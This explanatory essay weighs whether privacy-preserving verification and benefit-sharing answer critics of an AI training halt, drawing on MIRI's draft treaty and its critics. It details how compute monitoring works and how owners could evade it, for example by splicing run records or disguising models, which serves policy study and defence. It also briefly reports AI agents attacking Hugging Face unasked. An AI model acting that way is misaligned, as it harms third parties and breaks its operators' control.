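# Whether privacy-preserving verification and benefit-sharing answer critics of AI development halts

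## What is an AI development halt, and what do its critics object to?

An AI development halt is a binding stop on training AI systems beyond a set limit, for years or until stated safety conditions are met. Its advocates mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build it, and advocates think nobody yet knows how to control it.

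Some critics of a halt expect that rival states would never agree to one, and others that it would deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study. Two further objections apply even if states did agree and the halt held. The surveillance objection is that governments could enforce a halt only by intrusively monitoring computers and people. The exclusion objection is that a halt would preserve the present unequal distribution of AI, and of power over its rules, at the expense of countries that have little of either.

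### Training, inference and chips

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by running the model on examples, calculating whether raising or lowering each weight would improve the result, adjusting them all slightly, and repeating until the results stop improving. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests.

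A halt limits training, so people could keep using existing models, which might even get somewhat better. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) points out that language models give stronger answers when they can generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and that better hardware makes this cheaper even if nobody trains a new model.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, according to an estimate in the *Summary* of a draft halt treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for a halt. The draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the GPT-4 mark.

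Developers do this arithmetic on specialised AI chips, the best known of which is Nvidia's H100. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the computing capacity of most consumer PCs, and "H100-equivalent" has become a common unit of that capacity. Advocates of a halt want to regulate chips because they are physical objects that come from very few places, whereas anyone can copy software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

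The buildings that house the chips are also hard to hide. Andrea Miotti (2026) writes in *Persuasion* that the largest AI data centres draw as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti heads ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and this visibility is the core of his case that a ban is enforceable. If an authority knows where the chips are, it can estimate how much training anyone could be doing.

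### Halts and slowdowns

A halt stops companies from training models beyond a set limit, whereas a slowdown lets them keep training more capable models but over a longer period. Everyday usage blurs the distinction. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, calls for a "moratorium", a "pause" and a "prohibition" in one article, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), and appears to mean the same thing each time. The difference between a slowdown and a halt matters for both objections, because a slowdown among a handful of companies could rely on inspectors inside those companies, whereas a halt has to bind everyone who owns enough chips to pass the limit.

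Four public appeals have shaped the debate, and only one asks for a halt in the full sense. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. Although the letter set a capability threshold, it first asked for a voluntary and fairly short stop.

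The same non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, went further on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public firmly supports it. This is a call for a halt, though the statement sets no training limit and describes no means of enforcement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

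The two appeals of 2026 come from inside the industry and ask for less. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) covers the July publication of "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints it in full. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to control the pace of automated AI development, but leave open whether anyone should use them. Some signatories would personally go further. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

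Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate of slowing AI development, but he is also a critic of a halt. In September he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination. He writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), supports legal speed limits on AI that improves itself but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

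### The surveillance objection

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite pause*, gives the fullest version of this objection. He wrote the essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. Belrose took part in the same debate and refers readers to him for the detail. The argument has four premises:

1. Training a dangerous system keeps getting cheaper.
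2. A limit can therefore go on working only if it covers ever smaller computers.
3. Small computers are everywhere and in private hands, so monitoring them means monitoring people.
4. The reward for cheating is so large that only a very powerful enforcer could deter it.

Most of Barnett's figures support the first premise. Starting from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, he calculates that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. In 2023 that much computation cost on the order of $1 million. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and if that continues, the same training run would cost between $30,000 and $100,000 by 2033. A ban on advanced chips could raise prices, but Barnett argues that even a 1,000% increase might delay this fall in cost by only a decade.

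Better algorithms lower the cost further because they reach the same performance with fewer operations. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Ten years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of about 10,000. That figure deserves little weight because the estimate covers one field and has a wide error range, and ten years is a long extrapolation. The 10^24 FLOP figure is also a guess about what is possible in principle. By 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than ten times as much computation, and none of them was a superintelligence. Still, much slower improvement would only delay the point at which Barnett's conclusion holds.

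The second and third premises follow from extending this trend. A human brain runs on 12 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms, so human-level intelligence does not seem to physically require a data centre. Once somebody has trained a human-level model, others could copy it cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices.

Improvements in algorithms are even harder to police, because they often come from small experiments and published ideas. Barnett concludes that stopping them would take an unprecedented monitoring apparatus and a police force to suppress "what is ordinarily considered free speech". This description has some basis, since MIRI's draft proposes to restrict research into training methods that need much less computation.

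Barnett supports the fourth premise with the example of tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they want to eliminate them, but havens persist because each one profits from staying outside the agreement. He thinks a country that broke a halt could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. In his view, an agreement among sovereign states would not survive that temptation for long, and the alternative is something like a world government.

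Barnett concludes from these points that "a global police state" is plausibly the only way to sustain a halt for more than a few decades, though he says he is uncertain. To illustrate, he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vignette in which citizens may not take off a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, and officers can review the feed. He also argues that the harm would outlast the halt, citing East Germany, where voters still differ from those in the west decades after the communist state fell.

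Belrose adds that the governance needed to enforce a worldwide pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. She also argues that most of the halts proposed in 2023 would make the problem worse because they left hardware research alone. Graphics chip performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year pause.

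Advocates of a halt accept much of this. MIRI gives falling costs as its reason for restricting research as well as training. Miotti concedes that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become so small "that monitoring is rendered impossible", and sees this as a reason to act quickly. Neither side seriously disputes the first premise, but they disagree about how fast costs would fall once a treaty controlled chips and research, and about whether monitoring a computer has to reveal what its owner does with it.

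The objection is also much weaker against a short halt than a long one. While frontier training still needs thousands of chips in conspicuous buildings, inspectors have no reason to look at personal laptops. Barnett accepts this and says he is unsure about the merits of a brief pause, but he worries that brief pauses become long ones. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was meant to last three months and became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett doubts that developers could "prove" an AI system safe within decades, and a halt with a condition like the one in the 2025 statement would have no fixed end date.

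Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the arguments for catastrophe abstract and short of evidence about real systems. Some evidence of that kind has since emerged. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, though he also says that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The attack makes the danger less abstract, but it falls well short of showing that catastrophe is imminent.

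### The exclusion objection

A halt would take effect in a world where a few countries have advanced AI and most do not. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, looks at the debate from the second group in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026). Singapore and its neighbours are not frontier developers, he writes, and "the pause debate is not ours to drive". He wants close scrutiny of any rules that mainly reflect the preferences of the leading laboratories. He also asks what a pause is supposed to lead to, since one without criteria for ending it is merely a deferral. (Hahn is responding to an Anthropic report of June 2026, which he reads as a call for a worldwide pause. That is more than Amodei asks for in his own essays.)

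Hahn objects to having no say. He does not claim that a halt would deprive the region of access to AI or income from it, and Singapore is a rich country. The strongest form of the exclusion objection adds those two losses to his complaint. It helps to consider all three separately because a remedy for one may not address the others.

The first problem to arise would be access. If a treaty banned training above 10^24 FLOP, a country that had not already trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 could not legally do so, while the owners of the 30 or so existing ones might keep theirs. Everyone else would have to rent access from those owners, who could withdraw it. Miotti recounts that in 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's newest models, which forced the company to disable both.

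Access to chips is just as precarious. *Pause For Thought* (2023), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one version of a pause that would restrict chip exports to any country that neither cooperates with the pausing countries' regulators nor sets up its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports that even Amodei's milder plan comes with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

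The loss of income is harder to estimate. Companies that own finished AI models would go on selling them to buyers elsewhere during a halt. Barnett, who is not writing about poor countries in particular, notes that many economic models imply that AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer. If that is even partly right, a halt would postpone an enormous gain, and the delay would presumably hurt most where people are poorest.

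But how much of this loss a halt would cause depends on what would happen without one. Alberto Romero (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, observes that two American companies dominate progress at the frontier, and thinks that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, the gap would keep widening unless a halt stopped it. Critics who say that a halt locks poorer countries out are assuming that those countries could otherwise catch up.

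The objection that most countries would lose their vote rests on the proposals themselves rather than on a forecast. MIRI's draft gives authority to a council that consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. In a comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that Mowshowitz quotes, Dean Ball of OpenAI says that those two countries "seem like all you'd need to begin with" and expects them to sway others.

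China has also complained of exclusion. Romero quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to shut China out of the global governance of AI. The newspaper was attacking a slowdown led by American companies. MIRI's draft would give China a veto, so the complaint would instead apply to every country without one.

### The replies, and what counts as accepting them

Advocates answer the surveillance objection by proposing hardware that would let inspectors confirm, without seeing anyone's data, that no one had exceeded the training limit. To address the loss of access and of a vote, they propose an international agency that would share AI systems among its members and give them a say in its decisions. To address the loss of income, they propose a development fund modelled on the peaceful-use bargain, in which states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection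 in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

Whether critics accept these replies is a separate question from whether the replies are good. The evidence of acceptance comes in three grades. The strongest is a direct answer, in which a critic has considered the reply itself and accepted it, rejected it, or accepted it with conditions. The next is an indirect answer, in which a critic has judged a similar scheme, such as another form of monitoring built into chips or an earlier technology fund, and readers have to infer the critic's view of this one. The third is no known answer, which counts as neither acceptance nor rejection. Barnett's and Belrose's essays show why these grades are necessary. Both state the objection, but they appeared in 2023, two years before MIRI published its draft, so neither can be an answer to the verification the draft proposes.

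## What would a halt have to monitor?

How intrusive a halt would be depends on what inspectors have to look at. If they only had to watch large data centres, the inspections would affect the owners but not most other people. If they had to check laptops, the result would be close to the police state Barnett describes.

MIRI's draft treaty is specific enough to show what a halt would have to monitor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text and explain their choices in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they warn that many of their numbers are only best guesses. Under the treaty, a new technical body would coordinate the monitoring and answer to a council of the United States and China.

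### Training runs

The draft treats training runs differently according to their size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or oversight.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer needs approval before starting.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, although the technical body may make exceptions for things like self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from using them but could still prevent substantial retraining.

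To get approval, a developer must report all of its training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the site to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and each side can refuse permission or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

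This is a lot of access for a fairly small run, since 10^22 FLOP is a thousandth of the GPT-4 mark. A company that trained a model of this size on its customers' messages would have to open those messages to foreign inspectors. Under the draft, inspectors would be supervised while viewing the data, the site would log their access, and they could not take data or storage devices away. The commentary lists personal details, health records, banking data and trade secrets among the things these rules should protect. The rules make it harder for private data to leave the site, but inspectors could still read it.

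Exempting training runs below 10^22 FLOP from all oversight protects privacy much more simply, because students, hobbyists and most small companies could train models without telling anyone what they were doing or what data they used.

### Chips

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

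Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

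To find AI hardware, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments use sales and financial records, monitor power consumption, and interview technicians who know how to build data centres. Governments could send in the police if they suspected concealment. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. To stop people from assembling a forbidden cluster out of spare chips, governments would also make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, though they would not have to register every such chip.

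The figure of 16 is calculated from the speed of an H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The calculation assumes that a developer uses 8-bit numbers and gets half of the chip's maximum speed, or about 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen chips therefore perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, and need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could break the approval rule within about a week, and might well get away with it, but reaching the banned range would be too slow to be practical.

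A halt would also have to monitor what the chips at declared sites are doing. The draft allows for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Owners would declare what they were running, and the technical body could rerun some of those jobs to check the declaration. Chips might also carry a mechanism that would let the council disable them remotely if it could not verify compliance.

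Monitoring this heavy has precedents in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. But a data centre that runs a chatbot, unlike a reactor, holds millions of private conversations.

Scher and colleagues address this difference in a footnote. They write that inspectors should be able to check compliance without seeing confidential material that the chips hold, which could include users' data or military secrets, and that the methods should be secure and, "when possible", narrow. The footnote states a goal but leaves open how an inspector could check a job without seeing what is in it. Some proposals try to solve this with attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software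 it runs.

The draft also lets the technical body vary its checks by site. Facilities that matter for national security could have more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. That would help armies and intelligence agencies, which the commentary mentions, more than it would help ordinary users of a commercial chatbot.

If the technical body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a similar choice. States that do not trust the monitoring could demand to see everything the chips run, or disconnect the chips and lose the income from them. Privacy therefore depends on how well the monitoring works, because the two governments have more reason to insist on an intrusive method if they do not trust a discreet one.

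### Why 16 chips would not stay the limit

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only while training a dangerous model takes a lot of computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three every year. The largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would have to shrink at the same rate, to 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three.

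By MIRI's comparison, 0.6 of an H100 is about two to six consumer PCs. After five years, a single PC would be over the limit. Even if the cluster stayed at 16 chips, three years into the halt it would need only 27 days to train a model that would have taken it two years at the start.

The result depends on the rate of improvement, and the estimate is now more than two years old. The table below shows the result at other rates. The nine-month halving is the computer-vision figure that Barnett uses, and the twofold and tenfold rates are only illustrations.

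| Fall in the computation needed | Limit after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold each year | 8 H100s | 2 H100s | 0.5 of an H100 |
| Half every nine months | 6.3 H100s | 1 H100 | 0.16 of an H100 |
| Threefold each year | 5.3 H100s | 0.6 of an H100 | 0.07 of an H100 |
| Tenfold each year | 1.6 H100s | 0.016 of an H100 | 0.0002 of an H100 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the limit drops below one H100 within five years. Assuming a smooth rate is also optimistic, because some improvements arrive all at once. According to the 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold by itself. Another discovery of that size would cut the limit from 16 chips to about two, perhaps with little warning.

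Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) suggest in *Is a pause enforceable? New paper out* that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. Distributed training could make that point easier to reach. The draft counts chips as one cluster if their owner networks them to work together, even if they are far apart, but inspectors would first have to notice the connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

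This is very close to Barnett's argument, but Scher and colleagues want a halt. They agree that if the trend continued, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and say that doing so would be wrong even if it worked. They therefore want to stop the efficiency gains by restricting research.

### Researchers

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training methods that work outside monitored facilities, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. The technical body would ban some of the restricted work outright and monitor the rest.

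A country that joined the halt could not fund, teach or publish banned research. The United States did something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, created it. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

Each government would set up an agency to enforce the restrictions, which would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. International checks could go further. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were now working on closely related ones. The technical body could track where those people worked, and the two governments could place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

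The number of people affected depends on how far the monitoring extends. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ around a million people, although Scher and colleagues would rather monitor the companies than individual workers. Tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

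The draft includes some protection for the researchers. Their own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, and reports to the council should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. But the penalties could be severe. A footnote suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

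These clauses are the weakest part of the reply to the surveillance objection. They are meant to avoid monitoring everyone's computers, but they require monitoring the careers of several thousand researchers. This is much less intrusive for the public but much more so for the researchers. Hardware that hides users' data would not protect the researchers, because inspectors would ask them what they were working on.

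The restrictions might also fail to hold the limit in place for as long as intended. Even if they cut the efficiency gain from threefold to 20% a year, which would be a remarkable success, the 16-chip limit would still fall to about one H100 after 15 years. The paper says a halt could last for decades. It also acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, which would be hard to detect. The research clauses would delay the problem, perhaps for a long time, but governments could eventually face the same choice about home computers.

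### Who would see the information

The technical body would hold the chip register, monitoring data, inspection results and details of approved training runs. Under the draft, it must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, and it may not "filter or withhold information" from them. Both countries would also run their own verification with satellites, intercepted signals and cyber capabilities. Every member would promise not to interfere with that work or hide things from it.

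Scher and colleagues argue that neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to satisfy itself that nobody is cheating. An agency that filtered the evidence would have to persuade both governments that it had removed nothing important.

But this clause is hard to reconcile with the privacy safeguards. Under the draft, reports on researchers should keep sensitive information confidential, and inspectors at a suspect site should pass on only what is relevant. The sharing clause makes no exception for personal data. Inspectors could read training data at the site without copying it, so some private information might never enter the system. Two powerful governments would receive anything that did reach the technical body, including information about people who live in neither country.

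Two other sources of information are whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Members would have to protect people who reported violations, offer them asylum, and refuse to enforce any employment contract meant to silence them. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The council would have to agree to each visit, and no country would face more than 20 a year unless the council changed the limit.

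The authors concede that governments could misuse parts of the agreement, including the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because whoever first controls a superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. They expect narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency to reduce the risk of abuse. Their comparison depends on the forecast that superintelligence is near, and a critic who doubts that forecast has little reason to accept the monitoring as the lesser danger.

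### Models that are already running

So far, the monitoring has been about training. The draft mostly leaves inference alone, which is what makes narrow checks plausible. An inspector who wants to know whether a company is training a large model may not need to know what its customers are asking. Training by today's methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could allow one and prevent the other. (Here too, better distributed training would weaken the check.)

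This would change if a finished model were dangerous to run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on inference among the powers authorities may need, for example to prevent misuse or to stop AI systems from automating AI research. Scher and colleagues say such controls would need more invasive measures. In their draft, they judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves, but that judgement dates from August 2025. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already running, so a check on the size of new training runs would not have caught them. Inspectors looking for dangerous inference have to know something about what a model is being asked to do, which is much closer to reading people's conversations.

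The paper argues for starting a halt early, because a halt that begins before models become dangerous can concentrate on monitoring training, while a later one also has to monitor how people use the models.

### Designs that would watch different things

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes compute caps, as MIRI does, so authorities would again need to know who has large numbers of chips and how much computation they perform. The level of the cap matters a great deal for privacy, because a higher cap lets inspectors ignore more of the world's computers.

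*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a halt that would start later and end on a fixed date. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop frontier development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side would declare its computing capacity, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. Plan A would make research transparent, which is easier on researchers than a ban, but cheats could also use any published method for more efficient training.

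Counting chips would also become more important as the pause went on. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing capacity keeps growing even when everyone complies, so a secret project could more quickly reach the level at which AI development was paused. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by letting the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

The "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in an October 2026 working paper, would change the chips themselves. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run approved models quickly but be impractical for training new ones. The ability to train would disappear as the old chips wore out or went out of use. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarises the idea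 for newspaper readers, and Mint carried the article in English.

Some of these chips would have a single model's design and weights built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but few people want them because a new model soon makes them obsolete, a problem that a halt would remove. The proposal would also allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed places where researchers could use training-capable chips for openly declared work.

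If the design worked, inspectors would mainly need to watch chip factories, their suppliers and the preserves. They would have little reason to look at ordinary data centres, because the chips there could do little forbidden training, even if their owners wanted to. That would answer the surveillance objection better than any rule about what inspectors may read.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace what is already in use. In the meantime, governments would have to monitor existing chips, which would require a register of them and a way to check that nobody was training AI models on them. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian says that finding the chips should be fairly easy because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities, but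 that the tools for checking what the chips do are still in development.

Fithian is optimistic mainly because inspectors would be looking for a very large violation. He estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at half their maximum speed, five months of training would take about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The same chips would reach MIRI's limit in under three hours. A hardwired pause meant only to stop models well beyond Astra can therefore ignore many smaller runs that MIRI would ban.

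That advantage would not last if training kept getting more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a thousandfold difference would disappear in a little over six years. Mint's version of the article claims that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. It does not propose a ban on research, but progress might slow anyway because researchers outside the preserves would have fewer chips for experiments, though nobody knows by how much.

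Someone would also have to approve the models. Wesley Holliday tells Nautilus that the chips could run only models that had passed "some safety standards", but the article in Mint does not name a body to set or apply those standards. The approver would decide which AI systems most of the world could use. A government might want that power for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping out a model whose output criticised it.

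The companies whose models won approval would gain too. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. A country that wanted a model trained in its own language might then have to persuade the approver to accept it, find a preserve willing to train it, and wait for a factory to make the chips.

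## How can a chip prove what it computed without revealing the data?

MIRI's draft leaves open how inspectors could check what chips are doing without seeing users' data. The basic idea behind the technical proposals for doing this is that a machine processes the private data and gives inspectors only a short answer, along with evidence that nobody has faked it.

### Attestation

Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and software, works as follows:

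1. The manufacturer builds a secret number, called a private key, into each chip and publishes a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can forge one without the private key.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that someone with the right authority has approved its basic software. The chip will not run anything else. Because this software controls what the chip does later, it can keep records that the owner cannot switch off.
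3. The chip calculates a hash of its software. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.
4. An outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing the hash and that number, which proves that the report is new. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software that inspectors have already read.

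The outsider now knows that a genuine chip is running known software, and the report contains none of the data the software is processing. But the outsider has to trust whoever approves the software, usually the company that designed the chip. China might not accept Nvidia in that role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, suggests that the designer could give a chosen verifier the authority to approve the software.

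Inspectors also need to know what the software did. Baker and colleagues describe certificates that a chip would sign after each job. A certificate for a training run would identify the code, the data and the finished model, so the owner could not claim that the model came from a different run.

An owner might delete the certificate for a forbidden run. To guard against this, the chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that the owner cannot change. Inspectors could also compare the hours the chips ran with the hours the certificates cover. If 1,000 chips ran continuously for 30 days, that would be 720,000 chip-hours, and an owner with certificates for only 700,000 would have to explain the other 20,000.

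Disguised data is a harder problem. An owner could hide a forbidden model inside a file that looks like ordinary output, so the software has to identify which numbers in the chip's memory belong to a model. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

A data centre can also prove what it did without relying on its own chips to keep accurate records. For a training run, the process could look like this:

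1. The owner saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments.
2. For each segment, the owner publishes a hash of the code, the training data, and the model at the start and end. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the owner cannot change the records later without changing the hash.
3. Inspectors choose some of the segments at random.
4. The owner loads the records for those segments into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have secured.
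5. The cluster recalculates the hashes to confirm that these are the original records. It then repeats the training, compares the result with the model that the owner declared, and checks that the work followed the rules.
6. Only the words "compliant" or "not compliant" leave the cluster.

A plain hash can reveal a very simple record. If the record contained only "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. Owners therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

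In Baker and colleagues' design for a trusted cluster, the verifier supplies and operates the chips, while the owner controls the room around them. To control what leaves the building, the owner could block radio signals with a metal enclosure, supervise the operators' screens, and check that nobody left with a storage device. With this division of control, neither side has to trust the other completely.

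Inspectors can rerun a random sample of the declared segments rather than all of them. If a fraction *f* of the segments are false, each check misses them with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks catch at least one with a probability of about 95%.

The total number of segments barely matters. Three hundred checks work about as well on a million segments as on 10,000, even though they cover only 0.03% of the million. The fraction of false segments matters a great deal:

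| False segments | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

In a large data centre, a serious violation can take up a very small fraction of the computing work. If 100,000 H100s ran for a year at the speed MIRI assumes, 1% of their work would be about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30 times the draft's limit. A single run at the limit would take up 0.03% of the year's work, and inspectors would need roughly 9,400 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

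If the owner divided the year's work into a million equal segments, 9,400 checks would keep a trusted cluster of about 940 H100s busy all year. A data centre of this size could support that, though the burden would not be trivial. Smaller segments would reduce the computing needed for each check, but the owner would have to save more copies of the model.

### When the sampling formula fails

The formula covers only declared chips. Inspectors choose from the segments that owners have declared, and the operator of a secret data centre declares none, so even three million checks would not detect it. Governments would still need the chip register and searches in MIRI's draft to find hidden chips.

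Declared chips could also do undeclared work. To rule that out, inspectors have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done in the same period, using certificates or physical measurements.

The 95% figure also holds only if a rerun always exposes a false segment. If reruns exposed false segments only half the time, 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation.

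Honest owners could also fail a check, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding errors, so two runs of the same program can give slightly different results. Baker and colleagues think developers could make inference exactly repeatable, for example by using whole numbers and recording every random choice. For training, they point to experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

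Even a perfect rerun would not detect some forms of cheating. An owner could write "training" code that copies a finished model out of the data file. The rerun would produce the declared model, even though nobody had trained it that way.

An owner could also join the records of two different runs. Only the segment at the join would be false, so if there were 10,000 segments, 300 checks would find it about 3% of the time. Inspectors can run quick tests on every segment, such as checks for sudden jumps in the model's weights. They can also require owners to start from random weights and use the training data in a random order. But these defences are rules of thumb that researchers have tested in only a few experiments, and someone may find a way around them.

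### Other ways to check a chip

Rerunning is one of several methods, and each asks the verifier to trust something different:

| Method | What the verifier learns | What it must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed program | The chip's design, manufacturer and secret key | Little if existing chips are secure enough, but a great deal if they need replacing |
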